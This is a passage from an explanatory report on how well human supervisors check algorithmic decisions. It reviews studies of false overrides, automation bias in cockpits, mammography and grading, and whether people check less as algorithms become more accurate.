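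In another test, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for an algorithm that used 33 features of each photograph. The participants' guesses were related to the outcome even among groups that the algorithm had scored similarly.

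The method needs past cases with known outcomes and human predictions, and it assumes that future cases will resemble them. It also doesn't cover predictions that change the outcome. If a high risk score leads the police to protect a woman and she comes to no harm, the records will make the score look wrong.

### Spoiled answers in experiments

In several experiments, participants made a good algorithm's answers worse. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), for example, participants saw a model's judgement of whether a statement was truthful or deceptive and then gave their own. With a model that was 90% accurate, they were right 76% of the time. For every 1,000 judgements, the model would get 900 right and the participants 760, so participants must have overridden at least 140 of its right answers, a false override rate of about 16% or more. Telling participants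 about the model's accuracy and confidence didn't bring them up to its level.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its output. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how well American high school students had done in a national maths test. For each student, participants saw nine facts, such as family background and favourite subject. They could choose an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and the researchers told them that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Some participants had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could change it.

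Participants who couldn't change the algorithm's estimate chose to use the algorithm 66% of the time, and those who could change it chose it 7 percentage points more often. But their changes made the predictions less accurate on average, with a miss of 18.0 percentiles when participants could adjust the estimate and 17.4 when they had to leave it alone. Participants were not rubber-stamping, since they adjusted 63% of the estimates. However, they changed only 60% of the estimates that were off by 26 percentiles or more, compared with 64% of the others, and they made smaller changes to those very bad estimates.

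A loss of 0.6 percentiles is small, and an organisation might accept it if staff would otherwise refuse to use a better algorithm. The result about large errors is more worrying for anyone who relies on supervisors to catch them. It makes sense because the participants had the same nine facts as the algorithm. If those facts suggest an average student but the student is brilliant, the supervisor sees no reason to object. Sele and Chugunova didn't test experts or people with additional information.

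Green and Chen (2019) ran a larger experiment with a similar task, described in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They recruited 1,156 people online to estimate how likely defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested again before it, and 732 to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. Each person judged 40 real cases. One group worked without an algorithm, and five groups were shown its prediction, each in a different way. Green and Chen scored each estimate from 0 to 1, with the score falling with the square of the distance between the estimate and what happened.

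| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the algorithm's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Best way of presenting it | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People predicted better with the algorithm's help than without it, but not as well as the algorithm alone. In general, the groups that copied its prediction more often scored better. Both the people's scores and the algorithm's were modest, however. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.750, and someone who answered 30% for every defendant, which is close to the true rate, would have scored about 0.78.

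Green and Chen also checked whether participants relied on the algorithm more when its predictions were better. This happened in only one of the ten combinations of five presentations and two tasks, and in three the participants relied more on its worse predictions. Their reliance also differed by the defendant's race. When the algorithm's prediction was higher than people's own estimates would have been, participants who saw only the prediction moved about half of the way towards it for Black defendants and about an eighth of the way for white defendants. Their departures from the algorithm therefore added a racial disparity as well as random error.

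These participants were laypeople who had little information beyond what the algorithm already used. The experiments are good evidence that such people can't identify an algorithm's errors, but weaker evidence about a social worker who has spoken to the family.

### Why people overrule a better algorithm

Algorithm aversion is the best-known explanation for spoiled answers, but in the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues it depended on seeing the algorithm make mistakes. Sele and Chugunova point out that participants who received no feedback on the algorithm's performance either had no preference or preferred the algorithm. In 2018 Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its predictions, even slightly.

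Studies of algorithm aversion mostly concern forecasts, such as sales or a student's future grades, while studies of automation bias mostly concern diagnosis, where someone could in principle discover the right answer now. De-Arteaga and colleagues see this difference as one sign of which tendency is likely to dominate. Every forecaster makes mistakes, and a person who sees the algorithm make one may wrongly conclude that she would do better.

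Aversion to algorithms can't explain everything, though, because the participants in Zurich preferred the algorithm and felt more confident in its estimates than in another person's, yet still made the estimates worse. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people do this mainly because they need to feel useful. A radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may feel that she isn't doing her job if she agrees with the software every time. The article also suggests that people underestimate how accurate these systems are, even after seeing the figures.

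This makes the false override rate a problem in its own right. A supervisor who is not biased against the algorithm and is paying close attention may still change its outputs because that seems to be the purpose of the job.

### Judges who overrule bail recommendations

Professionals with extra information can also fail to improve an algorithm's decisions. In the United States, many judges see an algorithm's recommendation when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Green cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges often override recommendations to release, which has raised detention rates. Researchers can't directly check whether these overrides are mistakes, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime if released.

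In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed a way to estimate the accuracy of bail decisions despite this gap. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it at their own discretion, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

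A court therefore can't assume that a judge will improve on the algorithm just because she has heard the lawyers and seen the defendant, since those impressions may help some judges but mislead others.

The bail judges and the Allegheny call workers faced different kinds of error, which helps explain why their results seem to conflict. When the county's database wrongly returned a zero, a call worker could open the file and see the mistake. A judge has no file that shows whether a defendant will come back for trial. The studies also used different tests, since the call workers only had to come closer to a corrected score, while the judges had to predict better than the algorithm. Supervisors may well be good at noticing that an algorithm has the facts wrong but poor at improving its forecast when the facts are right.

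### The average across experiments

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an MIT study that combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The study reports the 370 results as Hedges' *g*, a difference measured in standard deviations, where about 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

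People and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). Combining them therefore helps an organisation that would otherwise use only its staff. For an organisation that could let the algorithm decide alone, the relevant cases are those where the AI was better than the person. In those cases, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Where the person was better, the combination did better than either alone, with a gain of 0.46 over the person.

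One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss kept the AI's accuracy at 73% and changed the task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so for every 1,000 reviews they must have changed at least 40 of the AI's 730 right answers to wrong ones. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so for every 1,000 pictures they must have corrected at least 170 of the AI's 270 errors, or 63%.

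Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is a hypothesis, because the experiments they combined were not designed to test it. If it is right, human reviewers may often be poor at judging when to overrule an algorithm, because organisations tend to adopt one when it outperforms their staff.

Almost all of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so a negative average doesn't mean that every less accurate supervisor does harm. The experiments may also not resemble real workplaces, because most gave participants little chance to learn when to trust the algorithm. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found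 that only 10 had told participants whether their answers were right. A typical participant did about 30 cases in one session without any practice.

When participants received both feedback and explanations of the AI's output, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30, though the data are also compatible with no effect). When they received explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two (−0.31). Berger and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation, since no experiment in the set varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Green and Chen did vary feedback, and it made their participants' predictions worse. After learning whether a borrower had defaulted, many participants began to answer 0% or 100%, as if the outcome had been certain.

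The criticism is fair, but it may not apply to many real supervisors, because staff in courts and banks often learn the outcome late or never.

### The Yale trial

In most of these experiments, people choose an answer or estimate a number. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, studied longer professional tasks in a randomised trial reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as revising a financial report or evaluating contracts, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. For tasks that needed only analysis and writing, they also graded what the models produced alone.

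On those tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52. The weakest models scored between about 3.3 and 3.7 alone, and the strongest scored between about 5 and 6, with the very best above 6. People working with either group ended up at about 4.3. Better models made the professionals faster without making their final work better. A grade of 5 or more doubled participants' pay from $15 to $30, so someone with one of the best models would probably have earned more by handing in its answer unchanged.

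Merali concludes that people improve weak drafts and damage strong ones. The trial doesn't quite establish this, because participants didn't receive a finished draft to check. They typed their own requests to a chatbot and put together their own submission, whereas the models working alone received the whole task. A participant who asked for help with one paragraph at a time may have submitted weaker work because she never saw the excellent answer the model could have produced, rather than because she damaged it.

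Readers of Merali's online summary, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, also questioned the flat line. One pointed out that it seemed to depend on two outlying models. Another said that without error bars, nobody could tell whether it reflected strong evidence of no improvement or a lack of data. Asked about the slope, Merali replied that the calculation gave more weight to models with more participants and adjusted for task difficulty. Merali writes in the summary that the cause of the pattern is unknown and that the experiment was not designed to find it.

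In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found losses when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) but a gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (0.19, from only 34 results and not statistically significant). The trial may still help to explain this difference. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from mid-2023 or earlier, when language models were weaker, and Merali also found that people improved on the work of weak models. If the strongest models now write better reports than the professionals who use them, the advantage for creative work may already have disappeared.

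## What is automation bias, and how strong is it?

Automation bias explains cases where a supervisor lets an algorithm's wrong answer through even though she could have recognised the error, for example by reading a gauge or opening a file. Supervisors sometimes have no way to recognise an error, and the term does not cover those cases.

The term "automation bias" comes from psychologists who studied pilots in the 1990s. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used it for the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. For example, a pilot with this bias waits for the alarm instead of watching the instruments.

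The psychologists distinguished two errors. An omission error happens when the automation fails to flag a problem and the person misses it too. A radiologist might overlook a tumour because the software didn't mark it. A commission error happens when the automation gives a wrong answer or instruction and the person follows it, either without checking other evidence or despite evidence that contradicts it. A pilot might shut down a healthy engine because a computer reports that it is on fire, even though the gauges show that the other engine is failing.

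A wrong risk score can produce both errors. If VioGén wrongly rates a woman's risk as low and a Spanish officer therefore gives her little protection, he has followed a wrong output. He may also have stopped asking about danger because nothing had raised an alarm.

### Telling bias from agreement

A high acceptance rate like the Spanish officers' can't show automation bias, so researchers plant wrong outputs, usually among many right ones, and count how many of the wrong ones people accept.

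Researchers also need to compare that count with the number of errors people make on the same cases without the algorithm. Suppose software misses a tumour on each of 100 scans, and radiologists using it miss 40 of those tumours. If they would have missed 35 without the software, it accounts for only five of the misses.

Some researchers instead give everyone the same wrong advice but tell half of them that it comes from a person, to test whether people defer more to a machine than to a colleague. If participants accept 40% of the wrong answers from either source, the researchers will find no automation bias, even though many of the algorithm's errors get through. For an agency that relies on supervisors to catch errors, it matters more how people who receive wrong advice compare with people who receive none.

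### Simulated cockpits

Mosier and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The pilots made omission errors about 55% of the time, though pilots also miss things without automation. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka acknowledges that this research had a working assumption that automation makes people less vigilant.

She tested the assumption on 80 students, who each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

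The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although they could have seen the mistake on the gauges or the map. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

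Students with the aid still did better overall, handling 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Its correct prompts gained them about 11 events, but they lost about two by missing events it didn't announce and about four by following its wrong instructions. They were almost exactly as accurate as the aid, which was right 88 times out of 100. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would have judged the aid a success and not noticed the bias.

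### Wrong suggestions in mammography

The best-known medical figures on automation bias come from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category suggested by what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

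| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience seems to have helped radiologists when the suggestion was wrong. The very experienced radiologists, who had more than 15 years' experience on average according to Inside Precision Medicine, did best in those cases. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

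The very experienced radiologists were right 37 percentage points less often when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. That gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If the radiologists would have been right 70% of the time on their own, right suggestions added about 12 points and wrong ones took away about 25. The published results don't include readings without AI, so nobody can tell how large each effect was. They also don't rule out that the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read.

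A smaller study published in July 2026 did include readings without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham asked ten readers to examine mammograms on their own, and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%, which is strong evidence of omission errors.

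The readers did not make more commission errors with AI. When the tool wrongly marked a healthy woman's mammogram, they cleared 39% of the cases, up from 21% without AI. A mark shows the reader exactly where to look, so a false alarm may be easier to catch than a missing mark. In Skitka's experiment, by contrast, students had to interrupt another task to check an instruction, and they followed most of the wrong instructions.

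The Nottingham readers may simply have become less willing to call women back for tests in the second round, which could also explain why they caught fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women. Everyone read without AI first, so the order of the rounds may have contributed. The tool was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a clinic would tolerate.

The harm from automation bias depends on how often the algorithm is wrong. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study of 40 clinicians looking for torn ligaments on knee MRI scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Those mistakes affected fewer than two readings in 100, while using the AI led to a net gain of about nine correct readings in 100. Patients whose scans were misread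 because of the bias were still worse off if the clinician would have read them correctly alone.

### Teachers who could see the right grade

In the cockpit and the clinic, people had to search for evidence that the automation was wrong. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) gave that evidence directly to 1,339 Greek teachers. They saw a student's exercise, a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an algorithm had.

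The grade of 5 was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. Each teacher then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| Suggested grade | Average distance from the fair grade, colleague's grade | Average distance, algorithm's grade |
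|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the algorithm label widened the gap in the harsh version by 0.30 points, or 22%. The difference in the lenient version was small enough to be due to chance.

The 22% increase amounts to only less than a third of a point on a ten-point scale. Most of the gap was there even when the teachers thought they were correcting a colleague. They may have found it hard to move away from any suggested grade, or some may have disagreed with the researchers about what was fair. A group that graded the exercise without a suggestion would have helped separate these explanations.

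Deference to the harsh algorithm was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain. Still, these results give schools little reason to assume that their most tech-savvy teachers will be the best at checking an algorithm. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference.

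### Why people accept wrong outputs

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort and rarely changes anything if the algorithm is usually right. People would then make commission errors because they don't look at the other evidence. But they might instead look at it and give it too little weight because a machine disagrees. Skitka devised a way to tell these apart by showing people the machine's advice and the other evidence together, so that nobody had to search.

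She asked 70 students to imagine that they were flying a plane with engine trouble. The computer told them to shut down engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The students made 18 choices and were told each time how often the computer and the gauges were right. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Another 69 students made similar choices about a car with a possible oil problem, with the same result. The results suggest that the students in the simulated cockpit followed wrong instructions because they hadn't checked the gauges. The results are weaker evidence about real pilots, who don't see a reliability percentage beside each instrument.

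The Nottingham team's eye-tracking measurements only partly support this account. When the tool had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on points in the image slightly less often (0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI) and for slightly less time. These changes seem too small to explain why readers caught so many fewer cancers. Some readers may have looked at a tumour without noticing it, or noticed something but decided that the software was probably right.

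People can follow an automated aid's wrong instructions even when they underestimate its accuracy. The students in Skitka's study estimated that about 82% of their aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. Their opinion of the aid did matter somewhat, because students who thought it gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them. A supervisor can therefore know that an algorithm makes mistakes and still fail to check for one in the case she is reviewing.

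Goulas and colleagues looked for the same explanation among the teachers. They estimate that the grader's perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the extra deference to the harsh algorithm, and its perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares come from separate calculations and overlap, so they can't be added. The teachers rated the grader after choosing their own grade, so they may have been justifying their choice. They also rated the human grader's ability higher than the algorithm's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the algorithm because it seemed more competent.

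Automation might also weaken checking by freeing people's attention for other tasks, but Skitka's results showed no sign of this. The joystick task never stopped, so students with the aid could have watched the gauges less and concentrated on the joystick. Yet they did no better at it than students without the aid, and didn't find the session any easier.

Time pressure and workload are plausible causes, but these experiments didn't test them directly. Every student in the simulated cockpit had the same tasks and the same time, so a heavy workload alone can't explain why those with the aid missed more events, though the aid might have done less harm if they had had no other tasks. Goulas and colleagues note that time pressure and fatigue could make people rely more on an algorithm or use their own judgement instead. To find out, researchers would need to vary the pressure while keeping the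 algorithm the same.

The remaining explanation is shared responsibility. People often put in less effort in a group, which psychologists call social loafing, and they may treat an automated aid as another member. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they gave these answers after the flights, so some may have been explaining away their mistakes.

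Skitka then tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. Participants missed about 31% of the unannounced events on average, so if the members of a pair had missed events independently, both would have missed the same one only about 10% of the time. One reason the pairs did no better may be that the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. The EU's AI Act requires separate confirmations for biometric matches, which gives each person less opportunity to leave the checking to the other.

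### Dutch officials who ignored the score

The evidence so far comes mostly from pilots, students, doctors and teachers. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested for automation bias in the kind of decision that public bodies make and didn't find it.

In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants played members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher they saw a short written evaluation from the personnel department and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and others that human experts had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to believe.

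| Participants | Dismissed the teacher with the algorithm's lowest score | Dismissed the teacher with the experts' lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In each group, between 77% and 89% of participants instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Citizens treated the algorithm's score much like the experts' score, but civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm.

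The civil servants took part in February 2021, just after a scandal over childcare benefits brought down the Dutch government. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of Moroccan, Turkish or Antillean origin. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials wary. Among civil servants who didn't know that public bodies use algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the experts was smaller and could have been chance.

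These results are good evidence that people don't automatically follow a score just because a computer produced it. Most participants seem to have trusted a description of the teacher more than any score, whoever produced it. But the results don't show that officials are good at catching an algorithm's errors, because the experiment had no right answer. If the scores were 95% accurate, the participants who followed them may have made the better choice.

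### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype and to ignore it otherwise. If an algorithm is biased against a minority, a supervisor with this tendency will be less likely to override the bad scores it gives to members of that minority, so human review will fail where it is most needed.

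In the second and third experiments, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch name for half of the participants and the name El Amrani, common among people with a Moroccan background, for the rest. Among citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch name. This difference just misses statistical significance in the usual two-sided test (*p* = 0.083) but is significant in the planned one-sided test.

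The difference also came mostly from participants who saw the experts' score, among whom the name raised the dismissal rate from 6.2% to 12.9%. Among those who saw the algorithm's score, the rate rose only from 10.6% to 11.6%. The experiment was too small to show that the name's effect differed between the two groups, but it provides little support for the idea that people use algorithms more than experts as cover for prejudice.

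The civil servants, in contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name (5.0% compared with 8.3%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again point to the benefits scandal as the most likely reason, but accept that officials may also have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey run by a panel with government links.

Judges in real courts seem to adhere selectively to algorithmic advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, which found that judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for Black defendants. This fits the racial disparity that Green and Chen found in an experiment with laypeople. But judges see much more than the score, so court records alone can't prove that race was the reason.

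*Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) studied how people respond when the algorithm itself is biased. In the study, 260 people chose applicants for two jobs with the help of scores that they could edit. For some participants, the scores discriminated by ethnic background, giving similarly qualified applicants different ratings. About 60% of these participants didn't notice the bias even when asked about it, and those with more negative attitudes towards the applicants were less likely to notice. Yet participants with the biased scores changed more of them than the others did. They seem to have sensed that individual scores were wrong without seeing the pattern, so a manager who asked them whether the algorithm discriminated would often have got the wrong answer.

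### Why the fields differ

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that automation bias is common in aviation and healthcare because people there use reliable automation every day and have learned to trust it. Most of their participants had little experience of algorithms in government, or had just read about a disastrous one.

Familiarity can't be the whole explanation. The students in Skitka's experiment had never used their aid before, had practised for only ten minutes, and thought it less reliable than it was. They still missed far more events than students without it.

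Whether people have to look for the contrary evidence may matter more. The students in the simulated cockpit had to look away from the joystick task to check the gauges, and the radiologists had to search an image for something the software hadn't marked. In the Dutch experiments, the written evaluation was next to the score in the same table. In Skitka's imagined emergencies, both sources were also side by side, and there too the preference for the computer disappeared. The Greek teachers, who could see which answers were correct, deferred only slightly more to the algorithm, and only when its grade was too harsh.

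This explanation comes from comparing experiments that also differ in other ways. The Dutch and Greek researchers compared an algorithm's advice with a person's, which would hide any tendency to accept advice regardless of its source. Testing the explanation would require running the same task twice, once with the contrary evidence in view and once with it a few clicks away.

If the explanation is right, officials may be more prone to automation bias at work than in the Dutch experiments. A benefits officer who doubts a fraud flag often has to open another database, telephone the claimant or ask for documents, and the result does not appear in a table beside the score. She also handles such flags every day, whereas the Dutch participants made a single decision. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that officials may defer more after repeatedly using algorithms that perform well.

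## Do supervisors check less as the algorithm gets more accurate?

Supervisors seem to check less closely when an algorithm is more accurate. The size of the effect is uncertain because few experiments have varied only accuracy.

A better algorithm leaves fewer errors to correct, so a supervisor may correct fewer even if she checks just as much. The performance paradox is the stronger claim that she also catches a smaller share of the errors that remain. This could happen because she learns to trust the algorithm, because people tend to miss rare things, or because she loses the skill she needs to recognise an error.

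### Learning to trust a reliable machine

Psychologists call it complacency when people monitor an automated system too little because it seems reliable. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested for it with a flight simulation. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Volunteers in the constant group caught about a third of the faults the system missed, while those in the variable group caught about four fifths.

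This is good evidence that people stop watching a machine that behaves predictably, but weaker evidence about the effect of accuracy, since the variable automation differed mainly in being unsteady. Later work by Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) addresses accuracy itself and suggests that people generally catch more failures when automation is less reliable. Complacency also seems worse when people have other work to do, so a benefits officer who reviews fraud flags between phone calls is more at risk than one who only reviews flags.

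Trust can also vary from one case to the next. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when an AI system's prediction was confident. That can be sensible if predictions made with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time, because a supervisor should then spend her time on the doubtful ones. But the same people also gave the predictions too little weight, so a supervisor can check less and still override the algorithm too often. The main reason was that people overestimated how good their own information was.

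### Missing what is rare

Even a supervisor who distrusts the algorithm may miss its errors if they are rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping pictures of other objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They had no algorithm to rely on, so rarity alone can make people miss more.

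People who label data for a living may have the same difficulty. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* reports a field experiment in which workers got feedback on a set of cases. The event they were looking for appeared in 20% of these cases for some workers and in 50% for others. The more balanced feedback helped reduce misses, as did asking for a probability instead of a yes or no.

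An algorithm that improves from 90% to 99% accuracy makes a tenth as many errors, so a similar effect seems likely, although checking a risk score is different from looking for an object in a picture. Part of the supervisor's reluctance would also be reasonable, because when only one output in a hundred is wrong, an output that merely looks odd is probably still right.

### Losing the skill to notice

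Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators lose skill without practice. The best-known recent evidence for this comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% after.

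The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of the drop. The study also measured how well doctors worked alone, not how well they corrected the software. Still, a doctor who finds fewer growths alone will probably also notice fewer that the software misses.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a model of why a better algorithm could make this worse. It assumes that people keep their skill mainly by dealing with the algorithm's failures, so rarer failures mean less practice. The share of cases that people must work on themselves to keep their skill constant is:

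*γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

Here *π* is the share of cases in which the algorithm fails, *φ* is how fast people learn from a failure, and *γ* is how fast their skill fades. Suppose *γ* is one twentieth of *φ*. If the algorithm fails in 10% of cases, people must work on a third of all cases to stay in practice. If it fails in 1%, they must work on 83%, which would eliminate most of the time savings the organisation hoped for.

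I chose the one twentieth only as an illustration; nobody has measured these rates for caseworkers or judges.

The result also depends on the assumption that supervisors learn less from checking a correct output than from diagnosing a wrong one. This seems plausible, but the difference will vary between jobs.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who learn a job with AI may never develop the expertise that supervision requires. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised the same question about newly hired call workers in Allegheny County.

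### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School, reports the most direct test of the paradox. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job and decide whom to interview. He told them to judge only mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew who was good at maths.

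He randomly assigned recruiters an AI system that was practically perfect, about 85% accurate or about 75% accurate, or no AI system. Recruiters knew how accurate their system was. They also practised on 12 applications, learning after each one whether they had been right. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The main analysis covers the remaining 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

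| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy score that includes confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 |

Recruiters with the better AI followed it more often and spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the worse one. Following a better AI more often is sensible, so the difference in time is more telling. But recruiters with the better AI took about as long as recruiters with no AI at all. This suggests that the mediocre AI made recruiters work harder, not that the good AI made them less attentive, as the paper's title implies. Clicks, which show how much of each application recruiters opened, did not differ significantly.

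The published averages also allow a rough estimate of the detection rate. For every 100 applications, recruiters with the better AI would have corrected about 8 of its 15 errors and wrongly overturned about 18 of its 85 right answers. Those with the worse AI would have corrected about 24 of 25 errors and wrongly overturned about 23 of 75 right answers. Correcting 24 of 25 errors seems too high for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own, and small inaccuracies in the averages would change the result. Still, the direction of the estimate fits the paradox, because recruiters with the better AI caught a smaller share of its errors. They also overturned fewer right answers, and the two groups ended up about equally accurate.

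Dell'Acqua concludes that better AI can lead to worse decisions, but the evidence is much weaker than the evidence about time spent. The difference in the share of correct decisions, 74.4% against 75.4%, could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). Only the score that includes recruiters' confidence shows a difference near the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

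The economist Jason Collins (2024) raises this problem in *Human-AI collaboration* and discusses which measure should count. Researchers often preregister an experiment by filing a plan before they collect data, so that they can't later pick the most flattering result. Collins writes that Dell'Acqua's plan highlighted the confidence-based score, but that he could not check this because the plan was under embargo. Dell'Acqua states that he preregistered both measures. If the two measures had equal standing, one clear null result and one borderline result are weak evidence that the better AI made decisions worse.

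Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about time and effort. He points out that besides changing the percentage, the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as performing "well" and making "some" mistakes. Recruiters may have responded to this wording. If so, an employer could keep the better AI and describe it more cautiously.

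Collins's main objection is that the experiment compares the wrong things. On its own, the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time, so recruiters who "fell asleep" completely would have done about ten percentage points better than those who intervened. Collins would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. That is a good argument about hiring accuracy, but it doesn't count against the claim that people check less when the AI is better.

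### Why vigilance gets more expensive

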